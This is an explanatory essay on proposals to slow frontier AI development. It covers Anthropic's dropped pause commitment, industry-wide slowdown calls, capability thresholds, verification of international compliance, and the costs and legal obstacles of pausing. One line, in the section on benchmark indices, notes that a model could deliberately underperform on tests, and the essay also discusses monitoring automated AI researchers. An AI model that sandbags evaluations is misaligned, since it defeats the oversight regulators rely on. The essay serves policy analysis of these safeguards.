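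Earlier versions of the policy went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

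Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the commitment before ever having to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also shows that a promise does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it.

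Two narrower promises to delay development remain. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained before it goes ahead, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The longer it waited, the more likely it is that a rival would catch up and the promise would lapse. The second applies if every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if others don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

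### Limits that would bind every company

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, yet all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. A rule that bound every company would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to stop.

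Anthropic had similarly asked in June for a way to slow or stop development if AI began improving itself faster than society could cope with, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In September Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

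Chan and colleagues list conditions that governments could place on companies before they expand automated research. Companies might have to monitor their automated researchers closely, consult more people outside the company, or keep capability gains within a fixed limit for each period. They might also have to run some systems on networks with no outside connection, which could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

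A limit on how much AI models may improve in each period would have to cover research as well as the models a company puts to use. Otherwise, the company could keep discovering improvements and save them up, and its models might leap ahead as soon as the limit rose. Research is harder to define and inspect than models in use.

Governments could instead set a series of limits on how capable AI models may be, and require a company to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one.

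One possible measure is perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It has no practical top score, and a company can calculate it after pretraining, before it has a finished product. But a company might reach successive limits very quickly. Suppose each limit were 0.05 below the last on the logarithm of perplexity, and a company's models improved by 0.15 a year. Getting from one limit to the next would take four months, or 12 days if the models improved ten times faster. The company would have to stop at each limit until somebody had judged its safeguards, so there would be strong pressure to judge them quickly.

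Perplexity also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. Reasoning models get much of their ability from those later stages, so a limit on perplexity could leave a lot of progress unrestricted. It might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. An index of many tests would reflect the later training, but it would be noisier, and a model could deliberately do badly on the tests. Regulators might have to use both measures and start a review if either crossed its limit, which would catch more cases of rapid progress but also cause more false alarms.

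The AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, wants to slow frontier AI development internationally. In its *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), countries coordinate before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. But the group's *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better in practice to start at home and then seek an international agreement. It argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This effect would last only until the Chinese companies caught up, so it could allow time for negotiations but not replace them.

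### Checking that other countries comply

A government that slowed its own companies would want proof that its rivals had done the same. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

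Under one possible monitoring scheme, each country declares its large data centres and what they are running. A device that both sides trust records samples of the data passing between chips and keeps them sealed. Inspectors choose some samples at random and rerun that part of the work in a secure facility, using the program the country declared. If the results differ, the country was running something else. Inspectors can check the declaration this way without taking away a copy of the model.

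Several imperfect methods of detecting violations can work well together. If six independent methods each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it in one of 64 cases. In practice, some methods would fail together. For example, a country that hid a whole data centre would evade both the devices and the chip checks, and only the methods that rely on people might reveal it.

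A limit on the pace of automated research would be especially hard to verify, because the same model can run on the same chips whether it is answering customers or doing AI research. Inspectors would have to know what people or other AI systems had asked the model to do, and companies and governments would want to keep that secret. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but would become less useful as software improved.

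Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, and that verification needs safeguards against abuse of power. This work would probably take years, so governments would have to start before knowing whether they would need it.

Such rules would also have to address suspicion about motives. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few days before its June call for a way to pause. Outside observers therefore linked its safety advocacy with its valuation. Inspections could help by letting countries rely on an agreement even if they distrust the people who proposed it.

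### What slowing down would cost

Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, a pause that delayed them by three months would result in about 250,000 more deaths. The number would be lower if clinical trials were the main source of delay, or if the pause covered only AI research and left scientists free to use existing models. It would be higher if the pause lasted longer, so the rule needs to set a clear end to the pause.

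Some campaigners want a permanent ban. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*).

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI while people still direct the work. Ball accepts that this could make AI more dangerous, but points out that the same abilities have good uses. A model that is good at designing dangerous chemicals may also find new materials, and a model that finds flaws in software reveals weaknesses that hostile states may already know about. Companies also need AI for safety work, such as monitoring other AI systems and studying how they behave. Ball thinks making AI safe would be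 much harder, and perhaps impossible, without this help.

The safety argument against a complete ban is strong. A ban would also be hard to enforce now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies. The safety argument against a temporary limit is weaker, because the limit could exempt safety research. But such an exemption would be easy to abuse because, as Ball notes, research into how models work can also make them more capable.

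The two sides agree on more than the slogans suggest. Ball supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight, and Anthropic told investors that such unsupervised development would not be safe. A law could, for example, require a person to approve every large training run. But this might not slow development, because someone who has to approve more and more runs may stop examining them properly.

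Companies that want to slow down together also face antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. A joint promise to improve products more slowly could look like such an agreement. The voluntary slowdown that Amodei called for could raise the same problem if the companies made it a formal agreement.

A law would avoid most of this problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby for a law together. But a law could distort competition too. Chan and colleagues worry that a government might slow every company except a favoured one. That concern is easier to address if the threshold is public and an independent evaluator applies it. Even a neutral rule can affect companies unequally. A limit on the level of AI restricts only the leaders, while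 a limit on pace might catch a company far behind that was improving quickly by copying known methods, so a pace limit should apply only near the frontier.

In the United States, the president may be the largest obstacle. Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, and ETV Bharat reports that the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in an emergency. But a secretary under such a president might never use that power, just as OSHA left its emergency powers unused for decades.

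Congress could instead make the duty automatic. The outside review would start as soon as an accredited evaluator reported that a company had crossed the threshold, and a court could enforce it if the company refused. This would keep officials from ignoring a correct report, but they would also have no way to stop a review triggered by a mistaken one. That is a good reason to make the review automatic but require a separate decision before any pause.
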